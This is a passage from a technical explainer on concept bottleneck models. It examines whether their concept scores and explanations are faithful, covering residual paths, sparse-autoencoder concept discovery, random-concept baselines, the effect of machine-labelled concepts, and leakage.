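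The residual can strengthen or cancel the effect of any concept, because a concept score is itself a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. The displayed concept weights don't reveal this, since they are the same in the hybrid as in the plain bottleneck. Take "stripes" with c = (2, 1) again, and give it a weight of 1. The image with the embedding (3, 4) scores 2, so the displayed contribution is +2. If the residual's weights are (−0.4, −0.2), its contribution for this image is −0.4 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = −2. The two contributions cancel for every other image too, so stripes have no effect on any prediction, although the displayed weight is still 1. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that the net effect of a concept may differ once the residual is present.

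They also examined when the residual changes a prediction. On both CIFAR tasks it did so mostly where the bottleneck's confidence was low, and they report that the changes fixed mistakes. These hard cases are the ones a person is most likely to want explained. On CIFAR-100, the hybrid is right on 68 images in 100 and the bottleneck alone on 52, so at least 16 of the 68 correct answers, almost a quarter, depend on the residual. Some researchers nevertheless defend side paths of this kind.

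In the plain version, a person can remove an unwanted concept from every prediction by setting its weight to zero, but in the hybrid, the residual may still carry the same information.

### Taking the concepts from the network

A designer can look for better concepts instead of adding a residual. The backbone was accurate before the conversion, so its embedding must already contain the information needed for the task. Several newer methods extract features from the embedding and then name them.

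Most of them use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each embedding a as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It computes

h = ReLU(W_E(a − b) + b_E)

â = W_D h + b

where W_E, W_D, b and b_E are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of h is the strength of one feature, each column of W_D is that feature's direction, and â is the rebuilt embedding. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h). The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second pushes most entries to zero. The hope is that each remaining feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as an antenna or a wing bar.

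*Discover-then-Name* (2024) applied this to CLIP and then, without a language model, named each feature with the word whose text embedding was closest to the feature's direction in the dictionary. The names can be good or absurd. In a later comparison, the features that counted most towards "bridegroom" for one photograph were called "bridal" and "couple", but the features that counted most for one melanoma were called "magnesium" and "ted".

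### Rebuilding the embedding from phrases

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, also start from CLIP and a sparse autoencoder, but use the discovered features only as a source of phrases. Their method, PCBM-ReD, works as follows:

1. For each feature, take the training images on which it is strongest. A vision-language model, Llama 3.2, describes what in each picture helps to identify the category.
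2. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, condenses the descriptions into short phrases and rates them. A phrase gets a high rating only if it is visible, helps to separate the classes and doesn't describe the background.
3. A greedy algorithm picks phrases whose text embeddings, added together in the right amounts, come closest to the embeddings of the images. It skips any phrase that is a combination of earlier ones.
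4. For each image, another algorithm writes the embedding as a weighted sum of a few of these phrases and throws away the remainder. The weights in this sum are the concept scores, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the rebuilt embedding.

The last step solves for all the concept scores together, whereas the original post-hoc method scores each concept separately. In the two-number example, scoring separately gave the image (3, 4) a 2 on stripes and a 4 on grass. Rebuilding the image from those scores gives 2 × (2, 1) + 4 × (0, 1) = (4, 6), which overshoots because the two directions overlap. Solving for both scores together gives 1.5 and 2.5, and 1.5 × (2, 1) + 2.5 × (0, 1) is exactly (3, 4). When the rebuilt embedding is close to the original, a linear classifier on it is nearly as accurate as one on the original.

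On the 11 data sets that LaBo used, PCBM-ReD averages 86.97% accuracy, which is 0.41 points below a linear probe on the full embedding and 1.25 points above LaBo. It falls furthest below the probe on photographs of skin lesions (81.4% against 83.2%) and satellite images (93.3% against 95.0%). Gong and colleagues suggest that general models lack the vocabulary to describe skin tumours precisely. On CIFAR-100, with the older version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used, PCBM-ReD reaches 70.0%, the linear probe 70.1% and the original post-hoc method 56.0%. Most of the accuracy that the first conversions lost was therefore avoidable, even without a residual.

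About 300 phrases were enough for nearly full accuracy on three of the data sets, regardless of the number of classes. The method can also start without labelled images by using CLIP's text embedding of each class name as the classifier's weights. Its average accuracy is then 69.7%, the same as CLIP's own.

The explanations are less convincing than the accuracy. One correct prediction of "Tibetan terrier" rested mainly on "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", "an animal with a black-tipped tail" and "a black dog with a short snout". One of "purple coneflower" rested partly on "red and yellow flowers". A phrase can get a high weight because its embedding helps complete the sum, even if it doesn't describe the picture. In a study with 39 volunteers, PCBM-ReD's explanations got better ratings than those built from phrases that a language model wrote without seeing the images.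 These ratings measure how sensible an explanation looks to people, not whether it is faithful.

A designer can specify the concepts in advance, because the fourth step accepts any list of phrases. Gong and colleagues tried a list written by a language model and one from WordNet, a dictionary database, but both gave lower accuracy than the phrases taken from the network.

### Choosing features first and naming them last

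*AnyBottle* leaves language out until the end. It starts with an ordinary classifier, called the teacher, on top of a frozen backbone, and with a sparse autoencoder that offers 8,192 unnamed features for images. It then builds a small bottleneck, the student, one feature at a time:

1. Find the images on which the student's output differs most from the teacher's.
2. In those images, find the parts that influenced the teacher but not the student.
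3. List the features that are active in those parts, and add the one that best accounts for the difference between the two outputs.
4. Retrain the student, and stop when it is about as accurate as the teacher or no longer improves.

On a set of ten everyday object classes, the 11th round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and the 15th added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls. Final training on the true labels teaches the student to predict from only the first few features, so it can stop early on easy images. It needed two features to be 90% confident that an image showed a gorilla, but 14 to be 95% confident that another showed a polar bear.

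| Task | Features kept | Accuracy compared with the teacher, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 everyday object classes | 34 | +0.3 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 |
| 15 vehicles and machines | 110 | +0.3 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 |
| News topics | 94 | −0.2 |
| Roles of sentences in medical abstracts | 100 | 0.0 |

Performance barely drops on most tasks, and lists of 34 or 37 features are short enough to read. The skin lesions are again the exception, because the autoencoder had learned its features from general web images. The drop was 12.4 points before the researchers adapted the autoencoder to the task.

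The method also depends on having a good teacher. In one test on the medical abstracts, the teacher was a small language model that had no training on the task and did only slightly better than chance. The resulting student was right 43.8% of the time, while a linear model on all the autoencoder's features reached 70.9%. If a teacher relies on a shortcut, a good student will copy it, and that problem is harder to notice.

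In the last step, a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, names the features, acting as an agent that investigates each one for up to 25 rounds. It looks at the images on which the feature is strongest, guesses what the feature represents, generates or edits pictures to test the guess, and measures how the feature responds. To test the guess "dog's ear", for example, it can recolour the ear or crop the picture to the ear alone. This would take too much compute for 8,192 features but is feasible for 34.

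The names can still be wrong. The agent called one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activate it seem to show the handle of a chainsaw. As with *Gated Concept Adapters*, the names aren't used in the prediction, so a wrong name can't be detected from the accuracy. The paper recommends that a person check every name, but leaves checking its own names to future work.

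A designer can't specify these concepts in advance. A dermatologist might want the model to use blue-whitish veils, but the autoencoder may not have learned that feature, or the selection step may leave it out.

### Retraining the concept layer on the new names

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) treat the name given to each discovered feature as a guess that may not fit it. So once a feature has a name, they discard the feature and train a new score to fit the name.

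They start with a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of any trained image network, not just CLIP. For ImageNet, it had 8,192 features, of which about 39 were active in a typical image. For each useful feature, they give GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it, and ask for a short name that doesn't include the name of a class. They merge names that mean the same thing. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images per concept for whether the concept is present. They use these surrogate labels to train a new concept layer on the unchanged backbone, then add a sparse linear predictor.

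Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $45 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. GPT-4.1 labelled the images in grids of 25 to save money. On the bird images, which also have human labels, the two sets of labels agreed 69.5% of the time. Showing GPT-4.1 one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have raised the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. The human labels are noisy, so these figures somewhat understate GPT-4.1's accuracy, but many of the labels used to train the concept layer are probably wrong.

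De Santis and colleagues compare methods at the same conciseness. For each prediction, they rank the concepts by the size of weight × score and count how many it takes to reach 95% of the total. They then set the predictor's penalty so that this count averages five. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Bird species | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
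| De Santis and colleagues, about 5 concepts | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| The same, averaged over limits from 5 to 30 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 73.6 |
| The same with an open model instead of GPT-4.1, about 5 concepts | 71.4 | 67.3 | 56.8 |
| Label-free method, about 5 concepts | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |

With five concepts, the converted model loses three to seven points, and the label-free method loses far more than it did with 25 to 35 concepts per class. The new method depends heavily on the language model. InternVL3.5, an open model, gave many features vague and similar names, which shrank the ImageNet list from 2,648 concepts to 1,768. Accuracy then fell below that of the label-free method.

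MIT News covered this work in *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*. The version that Engineers Ireland published says the researchers restrict the model to five concepts per prediction to keep it from using unwanted ones. The paper's limit is looser, because five is an average, the five cover 95% of the total, and the bird model still gives some weight to 271 of its 278 concepts. The paper acknowledges that the limit does not remove leakage. Once a prediction may draw on ten or more concepts, bird concepts with random names do about as well as the real ones. De Santis also says in the article that "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours."

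A designer can learn something from concepts found this way that a list written in advance would miss. For one photograph of a bridegroom, the converted model's largest contribution, +4.07, came from "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet". A man's suit with a shirt and tie added only +1.62. The model recognised the groom mainly by the bride, and would probably do worse on a groom who stands alone. These contributions explain the converted model, which has a new concept layer and lower accuracy, and only suggest what the original network does.

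As designed, the method doesn't let anyone choose the concepts beforehand. The labelling step would work for a name that a doctor supplied, but the program uses a discovered feature to pick the images to label, and a supplied concept has no such feature.

### How far the discovered concepts belong to the network

These features may not be the network's own concepts, because a different run might have produced a different list. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that small changes in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary size, penalty or random starting point can give very different features that rebuild the embeddings equally well. The quality of the rebuilding therefore can't show which list is right.

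Rocchi and colleagues argue that post-hoc bottlenecks with concepts from a doctor and those with concepts from an autoencoder are more alike than they seem. Both describe the embedding through a set of directions, but they choose the directions differently. A designer can therefore check a list of discovered features against a few concepts that experts expect to matter. The designer finds each concept's direction from labelled examples, then tests whether a small number of discovered features can add up to it. If no combination comes close to the direction for "blue-whitish veil", the designer has reason to distrust the whole list. A close match supports the list but doesn't confirm the names of the other features.

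## Do the scores measure the concepts they are named after?

Most papers on bottlenecks without human concept labels report how often the model predicts the right class, but few check whether, for example, the score called "striped" is high for striped things. Sceptics argue that accurate class predictions are almost no evidence that the scores measure the concepts they are named after, because a model can predict well from meaningless scores.

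Schmalwasser and colleagues tested post-hoc bottlenecks with random directions in place of concepts. They drew the entries of each direction from a normal distribution, scaled the direction to length 1, and trained only the label predictor. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the bird photographs and a set of artificial images, accuracy rose with the number of random directions until it approached that of a classifier on the whole embedding. Bottlenecks with real concepts, whether from labelled example images, ConceptNet or GPT-3, were only slightly more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions.

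### Why random scores predict well

A concept score in a post-hoc bottleneck is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, and enough different sums determine the entries. For example, if the embedding is (3, 4) and two arbitrary directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are named "striped" and "furry", the scores are 3 + 4 = 7 and 3 − 4 = −1. Half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 4, so the two scores contain the whole embedding.

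Suppose the original classifier computes its score for "tiger" as twice the first entry minus the second, which gives 2. A label predictor with weights of 0.5 on "striped" and 1.5 on "furry" gives the same result, since 0.5 × 7 + 1.5 × (−1) = 2. The two formulas also agree for every other embedding. The explanation would list +3.5 for "striped" and −1.5 for "furry", although both scores are unrelated to stripes or fur.

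Jiang and colleagues' test with 512 random words relied on the same algebra, with one score for each entry of the embedding. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that far fewer scores can be enough. If the third entry of an embedding always equals the sum of the first two, two scores determine all three entries. Their general construction makes three assumptions:

- Every embedding a lies in a linear subspace with m dimensions, so a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1.
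- The original classifier is linear up to the final step that turns class scores into probabilities. Its class scores are Wa.
- The concept layer multiplies the embedding by a fixed random matrix P with K rows, one for each "concept", and K is at least m. It may then apply a function that can be undone, such as tanh.

Without that last function, the concept scores are c = PUz. Because P is random, the columns of PU are linearly independent with probability 1, so its pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ recovers z exactly. This gives

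a = U(PU)⁺c

A linear label predictor with the weights WU(PU)⁺ therefore reproduces the original class scores for every input. If the layer applies tanh, the label predictor has to undo it first, which a linear predictor can't do.

Real embeddings don't lie exactly in a flat subspace, but some evidence suggests that they lie near a curved surface with few dimensions. A weaker result holds for such a surface, namely that enough random scores preserve the distances between all points on it to within a relative error ε. Apart from terms for the surface's size and curvature, the number of scores needed grows in proportion to m × log(d) / ε², where d is the length of the embedding. Recovering the embedding from these scores may require a non-linear predictor. In the experiments, however, even a linear decoder rebuilt the embeddings more accurately as the number of random scores grew, and prediction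 accuracy also rose.

Schmalwasser and colleagues built on two results from 2024. Midavaine and colleagues repeated the original post-hoc experiments and found that random concepts gave high accuracy in those too. Srivastava, Yan and Weng proved that the expected error from using random scores falls to zero as the number of scores approaches the length of the embedding. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "linearity problem" that lets recent models bypass the concept layer entirely. A linear concept layer followed by a linear label predictor amounts to a single linear classifier on the embedding.

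High accuracy is therefore not enough to confirm that the scores measure the concepts they are named after. The names could still be right, but checking them requires a test on images whose true concepts are known.

### A test with known concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues ran such a test on Elements, a set of artificial pictures of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. The task has 36 classes, so guessing is right about 3% of the time. For each concept layer, they compared a label predictor that learned its weights from the concept scores in the usual way with one that applied the correct rule for deriving the class from the true concepts. Both should do well if the scores measure the concepts. If only the learned predictor does well, it has adapted to scores that don't match their names.

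Some of the concept layers learned from correct labels on different kinds of pictures from the task's, and others from machine labels on the task's own pictures. The label-free method took its machine labels from CLIP or DINOv3, another image model. VLG-CBM, a method by Srivastava, Yan and Weng, uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes any phrase and draws boxes around the matching parts of a picture. A concept counts as present if the detector's confidence in at least one box for it exceeds a set threshold. The table gives percentages.

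| How the concept layer learned | Concept scores right | Learned predictor right | Correct rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, pictures from the task | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct labels, several objects that all show the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Correct labels, several objects of which at least one shows it | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Correct labels, very different images such as abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
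| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The learned predictor is almost perfect in every row, so we can't use its accuracy to tell the good concept layers from the bad ones. With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule does barely better than guessing.

Even the share of correct concept scores can mislead. Grounding DINO's scores are 85% correct, probably because most concepts are absent from any one picture and the detector rarely found the ones that were present. A scorer that marks nearly every concept "absent" is useless even though most of its scores are correct. In the second row, only 70% of the scores are correct, yet the correct rule still works. The concept directions in that row were almost the same as the true ones, so perhaps only the cutoff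 between "present" and "absent" was wrong.

The test shows that a bottleneck can predict every class correctly while most of its explanations are wrong. It doesn't measure how often such failures happen with ordinary photographs. Grounding DINO learned from natural images, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its failure to the unfamiliar pictures of geometric shapes on a white background.

### Concepts learned from other images

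The 21% result points to a risk in the original post-hoc method, which learns each concept from a separate collection of example images. The concept layer was right 98% of the time on images like the ones it learned from, but only 77% of the time on the task's pictures, because stripes in an abstract pattern and stripes on a small square produce different embeddings. A designer who tested it only on the first kind of image would have missed the problem.

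A result from learning theory limits how large the error can get:

error on the task ≤ error on the examples + ½ × divergence + two further terms

One of the further terms shrinks as the collections grow. The other is small if the concept means the same in both collections and a single scorer could fit both. The divergence measures how different the two collections are. To estimate it, one trains a simple classifier to tell which collection an image came from and computes 2 × (1 − 2e), where e is the share of images the classifier gets wrong. The divergence is 0 if the classifier can only guess (e = 0.5) and 1.6 if it is wrong 10% of the time.

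The check needs no concept labels on the task's images. A hospital that learned "blue-whitish veil" from another clinic's photographs could train a classifier to tell the two clinics' photographs apart, and distrust the concept if the classifier did so easily. On Elements, the estimated divergence correlated with the actual loss of concept accuracy at above 0.9. The correlation was above 0.85 in a test with the bird photographs and Broden, the general collection that supplied the original method's concepts.

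The formula gives only a weak guarantee. With a divergence of 1.6, it allows the error on the task to be 0.8 higher than the error on the examples, when the largest possible error is 1. It is more useful for choosing between several collections of examples.

### Why systematic errors do more harm than random ones

In the Elements test, random errors in a quarter of the labels hardly affected the scores. Machine labels sometimes had a similar share of errors but harmed the scores far more, because their errors followed a pattern.

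Suppose a team wants a score for "boat" and has 1,000 photographs, of which 400 show water and 100 of those also show a boat. One annotator makes random errors on 30% of the photographs, so photographs with a boat get a "yes" 70% of the time and the others 30% of the time. A concept layer that learns from these labels will give scores near 0.7 to boats and near 0.3 to everything else, and a cutoff of 0.5 will still separate them. A second annotator answers "yes" whenever there is water. This annotator is also wrong on 30% of the photographs, but the concept layer will learn to detect water instead of boats. It will give photographs of empty lakes a high score for "boat", and more labels from the same annotator won't fix this.

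Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition for when wrong labels do no harm. It applies to a linear concept layer trained with one of the usual losses. Training on machine labels stops when the average of

(score − machine label) × embedding entry

is zero for every concept and every entry. To be the best fit to the true labels as well, the layer would need the same average with the true label in place of the machine label to be zero. Subtracting one from the other leaves

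average of (machine label − true label) × embedding entry = 0

So the machine labels must either be correct or have errors that are unrelated to everything the embedding contains. In the boat example, if an entry of the embedding is 1 for photographs with water and 0 for the rest, the average is 0.3 for the annotator who confuses boats with water and 0.06 for the one who makes random errors. Strictly speaking, random flips also break the condition. They pull all scores towards the middle, as the 0.7 and 0.3 show, but keep them in the right order, which is enough for a yes/no decision.

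The researchers then measured how strongly each annotator's errors correlate with the entries of the embedding. On Elements and on 50 of the bird concepts, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all had clear patterns, while random errors in 40% of the labels had none. Some of the apparent errors on the birds may be mistakes in the human labels, which are also noisy.

The strength of the pattern is a poor guide by itself, because the size of the errors also matters. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is the better annotator by this criterion, but its labels led to the 4% in the table. Computing either the strength of the pattern or the size of the errors requires the true concepts.

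Systematic errors also occur with ordinary images. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak et al., 2026) found that CLIP wrongly marks concepts as present or absent in settings that many concept bottlenecks use. The paper's remedy first locates the concept's pixels, which should help when the surroundings cause the error, as the water does in the boat example.

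### How well machine labels agree with human ones

In 2025, Debole and colleagues compared machine labels with existing concept labels on three data sets. The first contains artificial 3D scenes with 42 concepts for the object's size and shape and the colours of the object, floor and wall. The second contains photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as "eyeglasses" and "smiling", and the third contains the bird photographs with 112 concepts. The machine annotators were CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA-Phi3, a small open vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. In the table, precision is the share of an annotator's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the concepts present that the annotator finds.

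| Annotator | 3D scenes, precision / recall | Celebrities, precision / recall | Birds, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No annotator does well on all three data sets. Grounding DINO is nearly as good as people on the birds but poor on the 3D scenes. Only five of the 42 concepts apply to any one scene, so random "yes" answers would be right about 12% of the time, and LLaVA's precision is hardly better. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models do poorly on these artificial images because the images differ too much from the training data, not because the models can't recognise colours and simple shapes.

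Two details of the procedure favor the machine labels. First, CLIP produces similarities rather than yes/no answers, so the researchers fitted a separate logistic regression for each concept to convert its embeddings. CLIP may do worse without this step. Second, the prompt for LLaVA named the image's class before asking about the concept. For the birds, LLaVA could therefore answer from information about the species learned in training, with little use of the picture. Such answers would tend to agree with the human labels, because those are majority votes for each species. In the celebrity data, the class is the person's gender, so the prompt included the label that the bottleneck was supposed to predict from the concepts.

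### Good predictions from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained complete bottlenecks on each data set. They gave every method the same list of concepts, the one with human labels, so that differences in the lists couldn't affect the comparison.

Both the 2025 version and the 2026 journal version describe their measure of concept quality as the area under the ROC curve, on which guessing gives 0.5. But they report 0.31 for LaBo and the label-free method on the 3D scenes and 0.25 for both on the birds, which would mean the scores are systematically backwards. *Concepts Worth Having*, by most of the same researchers, tested the same methods on the same data and reported 0.72 for both on the 3D scenes. The lower figures look more like the area under a precision-recall curve, on which guessing scores about as high as the share of concepts present, here between 14% and 22%. The next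 table therefore uses the later figures from *Concepts Worth Having*, with the F1 score for the labels, where 1 is perfect, and the area under the ROC curve for the concepts.

| Method | 3D scenes, labels / concepts | Celebrities, labels / concepts | Birds, labels / concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, all human concept labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.69 / 0.97 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.98 / 0.66 | 0.27 / 0.66 |
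| Label-free method | 0.96 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.91 |

On the corrected scale, most of the concept scores are better than guessing. This is less alarming than the original figures, but the main finding still holds. On the celebrity photographs, all three methods predict gender at least as well as the model with human concept labels, although their concepts are much less accurate. On the birds, the label-free method's concept scores are slightly worse than guessing, but it predicts the species almost as well as the ordinary bottleneck. VLG-CBM has far more accurate bird concepts but predicts the species less well.

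LaBo's 0.27 on the birds fits the argument about random scores. In its own paper, LaBo reached 81.9% accuracy on these birds with 10,000 concepts, but in this comparison it had 112. Debole and colleagues suggest that long lists let through more information about the class, whatever the concepts mean. They also point out that LaBo was the only method compared without a backbone trained on birds, so the length of the list explains only part of the drop.

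A score may also respond to several concepts at once. To measure this, the researchers train a second model to predict the true concepts from the scores, and record how much each score contributes to each true concept. If Pⱼ is the share of a score's contribution that goes to concept j, and there are k concepts, its disentanglement is

D = 1 + Σ Pⱼ log_k Pⱼ

The measure is 1 for a score that helps predict only one concept and 0 for a score that helps equally with all of them. With 39 concepts, it is 1 − log₃₉ 2, or about 0.81, for a score that helps equally with two concepts and no others. On the celebrity photographs, the model with human labels averaged 0.75, and the three machine-labelled methods averaged between 0.22 and 0.29. The scores for "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling" were among the most mixed in the CLIP-based methods. The measure is somewhat unfair where concepts occur together,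 as beards and goatees do, but this also affected the model with human labels.

### Newer annotators and text

All these tests use images, and most of the annotating models are several generations behind current ones. Debole and colleagues left out larger vision-language models because of the cost, though they acknowledged that these might give better labels. Better models should make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be just as systematic, and for the concept scores that matters at least as much as the number of errors.

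There is less evidence on text. In Ludan and colleagues' study, GPT-4's concept scores matched people's answers much better on restaurant reviews than on fake news. In Balek and colleagues' study, Llama 2's grammar ratings agreed only weakly with a grammar checker's results. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested whether the errors followed a pattern.

For text, the argument about random scores holds for methods like CB-LLM, which compute hundreds of continuous scores from an embedding, but it barely applies to a short list of yes/no answers. Three such answers about an email have only eight possible combinations, too few to rebuild an embedding, so if a filter predicts phishing well from them, the answers must carry real information about phishing.

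That information may still have the wrong name, because language models make systematic errors about text too. For example, the models that Benara and colleagues tested labeled most texts from quantitative fields as math research. A "math research" score would therefore be very useful to a classifier for scientific papers, but anyone who read the classifier's explanations would believe that it relied on mathematics.

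### Limiting the number of concepts

One way to answer the sceptics is to limit each prediction to a few concepts, as De Santis and colleagues do. The label predictor then can't rebuild the embedding from the scores, so good accuracy is harder to reach by accident. On the bird data, the limit had stopped helping by about ten concepts per prediction, when randomly named concepts gave about the same accuracy as real ones.

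A low limit makes accuracy better evidence that the scores are informative, but it doesn't test whether they measure the concepts they are named after. The concepts in Elements were only shapes, colours and textures, and the learned predictor still classified everything correctly from scores that didn't work with the correct rule.

Tapli and colleagues propose inserting a non-linear layer between the concept scores and the classifier, so that the two steps no longer collapse into one linear classifier. This remedy also does not address whether a score measures the concept it is named after, since a score for "boat" that detects water will pass through the layer like any other score.

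### Measuring the uncertainty of machine labels

Another reply is to keep only the labels that are likely to be right. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a method with a mathematical guarantee. GPT-3 lists concepts for each class, and Grounding DINO looks for the concepts of an image's own class and gives each detection a confidence. The method keeps a concept if its confidence is at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ keeps more concepts. It chooses λ with the help of three losses, each of which is at most 1:

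- Discriminability is 1 minus a ratio, the similarity of the image to the chosen concepts divided by its similarity to all the concepts of other classes.
- Coverage is the average distance from each concept on the class's list to the nearest chosen one.
- Diversity is 1 minus another ratio, the total distance between the chosen concepts divided by the total distance between all concepts on the class's list.

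The user sets a limit α for each loss. On a separate set of N images, the program finds the smallest λ for which the average loss is at most

α − (1 − α) / N

With α = 0.2 and N = 1,000, this is 0.1992. The program does this for all three losses and uses the largest of the three λ values. If new images come from the same source as these N, the expected value of each loss is guaranteed to stay below its limit. The experimental results support this. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.7 on discriminability, the method scored 0.68, LaBo 0.88 and VLG-CBM 0.99.

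But the guarantee doesn't cover whether a concept is in the picture. All three losses are computed from similarities between embeddings, and none compares a label with the truth. Adding another concept, even a false one, can only lower them. Suppose GPT-3 lists "yellow legs" for a species, and a photograph shows the bird sitting on its nest with its legs hidden. Including "yellow legs" still improves all three losses. Only the detector's confidence can keep the concept out, and Li and Huai don't test that confidence against human labels.

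The gains in accuracy are also modest. On the birds, the method was right 75.5% of the time and VLG-CBM 74.4%. On the species that each model recognised worst, the method scored 25.0% and VLG-CBM 20.0%. This second gain came from extra training images, made by pasting cut-outs of rare concepts into other photographs. Without them, the method also scored 20.0%.

### Adding a few human labels

The most direct response is to have people label a small part of the data. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues start with 40 labelled images and add 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340, which is 0.7% of the 3D scenes and 7% of the much smaller set of bird photographs. They also add a set of skin photographs, where the concepts are seven types of lesion and the label is benign or malignant.

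Their method, VH-CBM, ignores the similarity between images and phrases. It uses the image embeddings only to judge which images resemble each other, and spreads the human labels from each labelled image to similar ones. The tool for this is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for a new point from the known values of points nearby. The influence of one image on another depends on the distance between their embeddings:

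influence = α² × exp(−distance² / (2ρ²))

The model learns the values of α and ρ. The influence is 61% of its maximum at a distance of ρ and about 1% at three times that distance. An image far from every labelled one therefore gets an uncertain score, and the program uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts people should label next.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve for the concepts.

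| Concept labels | 3D scenes | Celebrities | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labels, best of three methods | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, 340 labelled images | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP embeddings | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3 embeddings | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, all images labelled | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

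VH-CBM ranks first among the methods that use few or no human labels, and on the skin lesions it matches a model trained with all the human labels. Much of the benefit comes from the human labels themselves, since an ordinary bottleneck trained on 340 labelled images (second row) had better concepts than every machine-labelled method on three of the four data sets. With DINOv3 embeddings, a simple linear classifier for each concept did at least as well as VH-CBM on the celebrities and the skin lesions.

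The Gaussian process does give better-calibrated scores, meaning that concepts scored at 0.8 are present about 80% of the time. VH-CBM's calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.04, while the ordinary bottleneck's was above 0.3 even with all the human labels. A doctor can therefore treat VH-CBM's scores as approximate probabilities that the concepts are present. VH-CBM's uncertainty estimates also draw on people's judgements of the concepts, and Li and Huai's method lacks estimates of this kind.

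Labelling even a few hundred examples can take a lot of work. For the birds, 340 photographs with 112 concepts each require up to 38,000 judgements, although VH-CBM can skip those it already predicts with high confidence. The skin data are unusually favourable because doctors had already diagnosed the type of lesion, which largely determines whether it is malignant. Every new concept also needs new labels, which makes it less attractive to let a language model propose concepts freely.

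A short list of questions about text takes much less work to check. Labelling 340 emails on the three phishing questions requires 1,020 judgements, perhaps a day or two of work. If the language model agreed with the person on 90% of the answers to one question, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. Reading the disagreements would also reveal patterns, such as a "yes" to time pressure for every email with an exclamation mark. Rare concepts are harder to check. If only one email in 50 asks the reader to open an attachment, a random sample of 340 will contain about seven, and the designer would have to search for more.

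## Does the prediction rest only on the named concepts?

The phishing filter may block an email for a reason that isn't among its three concepts, even if a designer has checked a few hundred emails by hand and found all three scores to be right. Information beyond the three concepts can reach the prediction through a residual, or through the concept scores themselves, which is called leakage.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a prediction depends only on the named concepts. Some think it should, because otherwise someone who reads the scores and weights doesn't learn all the reasons for the prediction. Tapli and colleagues object to residuals on this ground. Others, including Espinosa Zarlenga, accept using other information because the named concepts almost never contain everything needed to predict the label, and a model limited to them will often be too inaccurate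 to use.

### How a probability can carry more than its concept

Take 200 invented emails, half of them phishing. Time pressure is equally common in both halves, so knowing whether an email applies it doesn't help to find the phishing. A scorer gives each email a probability of time pressure:

| Emails | Number | Time pressure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 50 | yes | 0.95 |
| Ordinary | 50 | yes | 0.75 |
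| Phishing | 50 | no | 0.05 |
| Ordinary | 50 | no | 0.05 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the scorer correctly identifies whether each email applies time pressure. But a label predictor that blocks every email with a score above 0.85 is right on 150 of the 200, while one that used the true yes-or-no answers about time pressure would be right on only 100. Perhaps the phishing emails use stock phrases that receive especially high scores. The explanation for each blocked email would be "time pressure", although the filter lets through 50 others that also apply time pressure.

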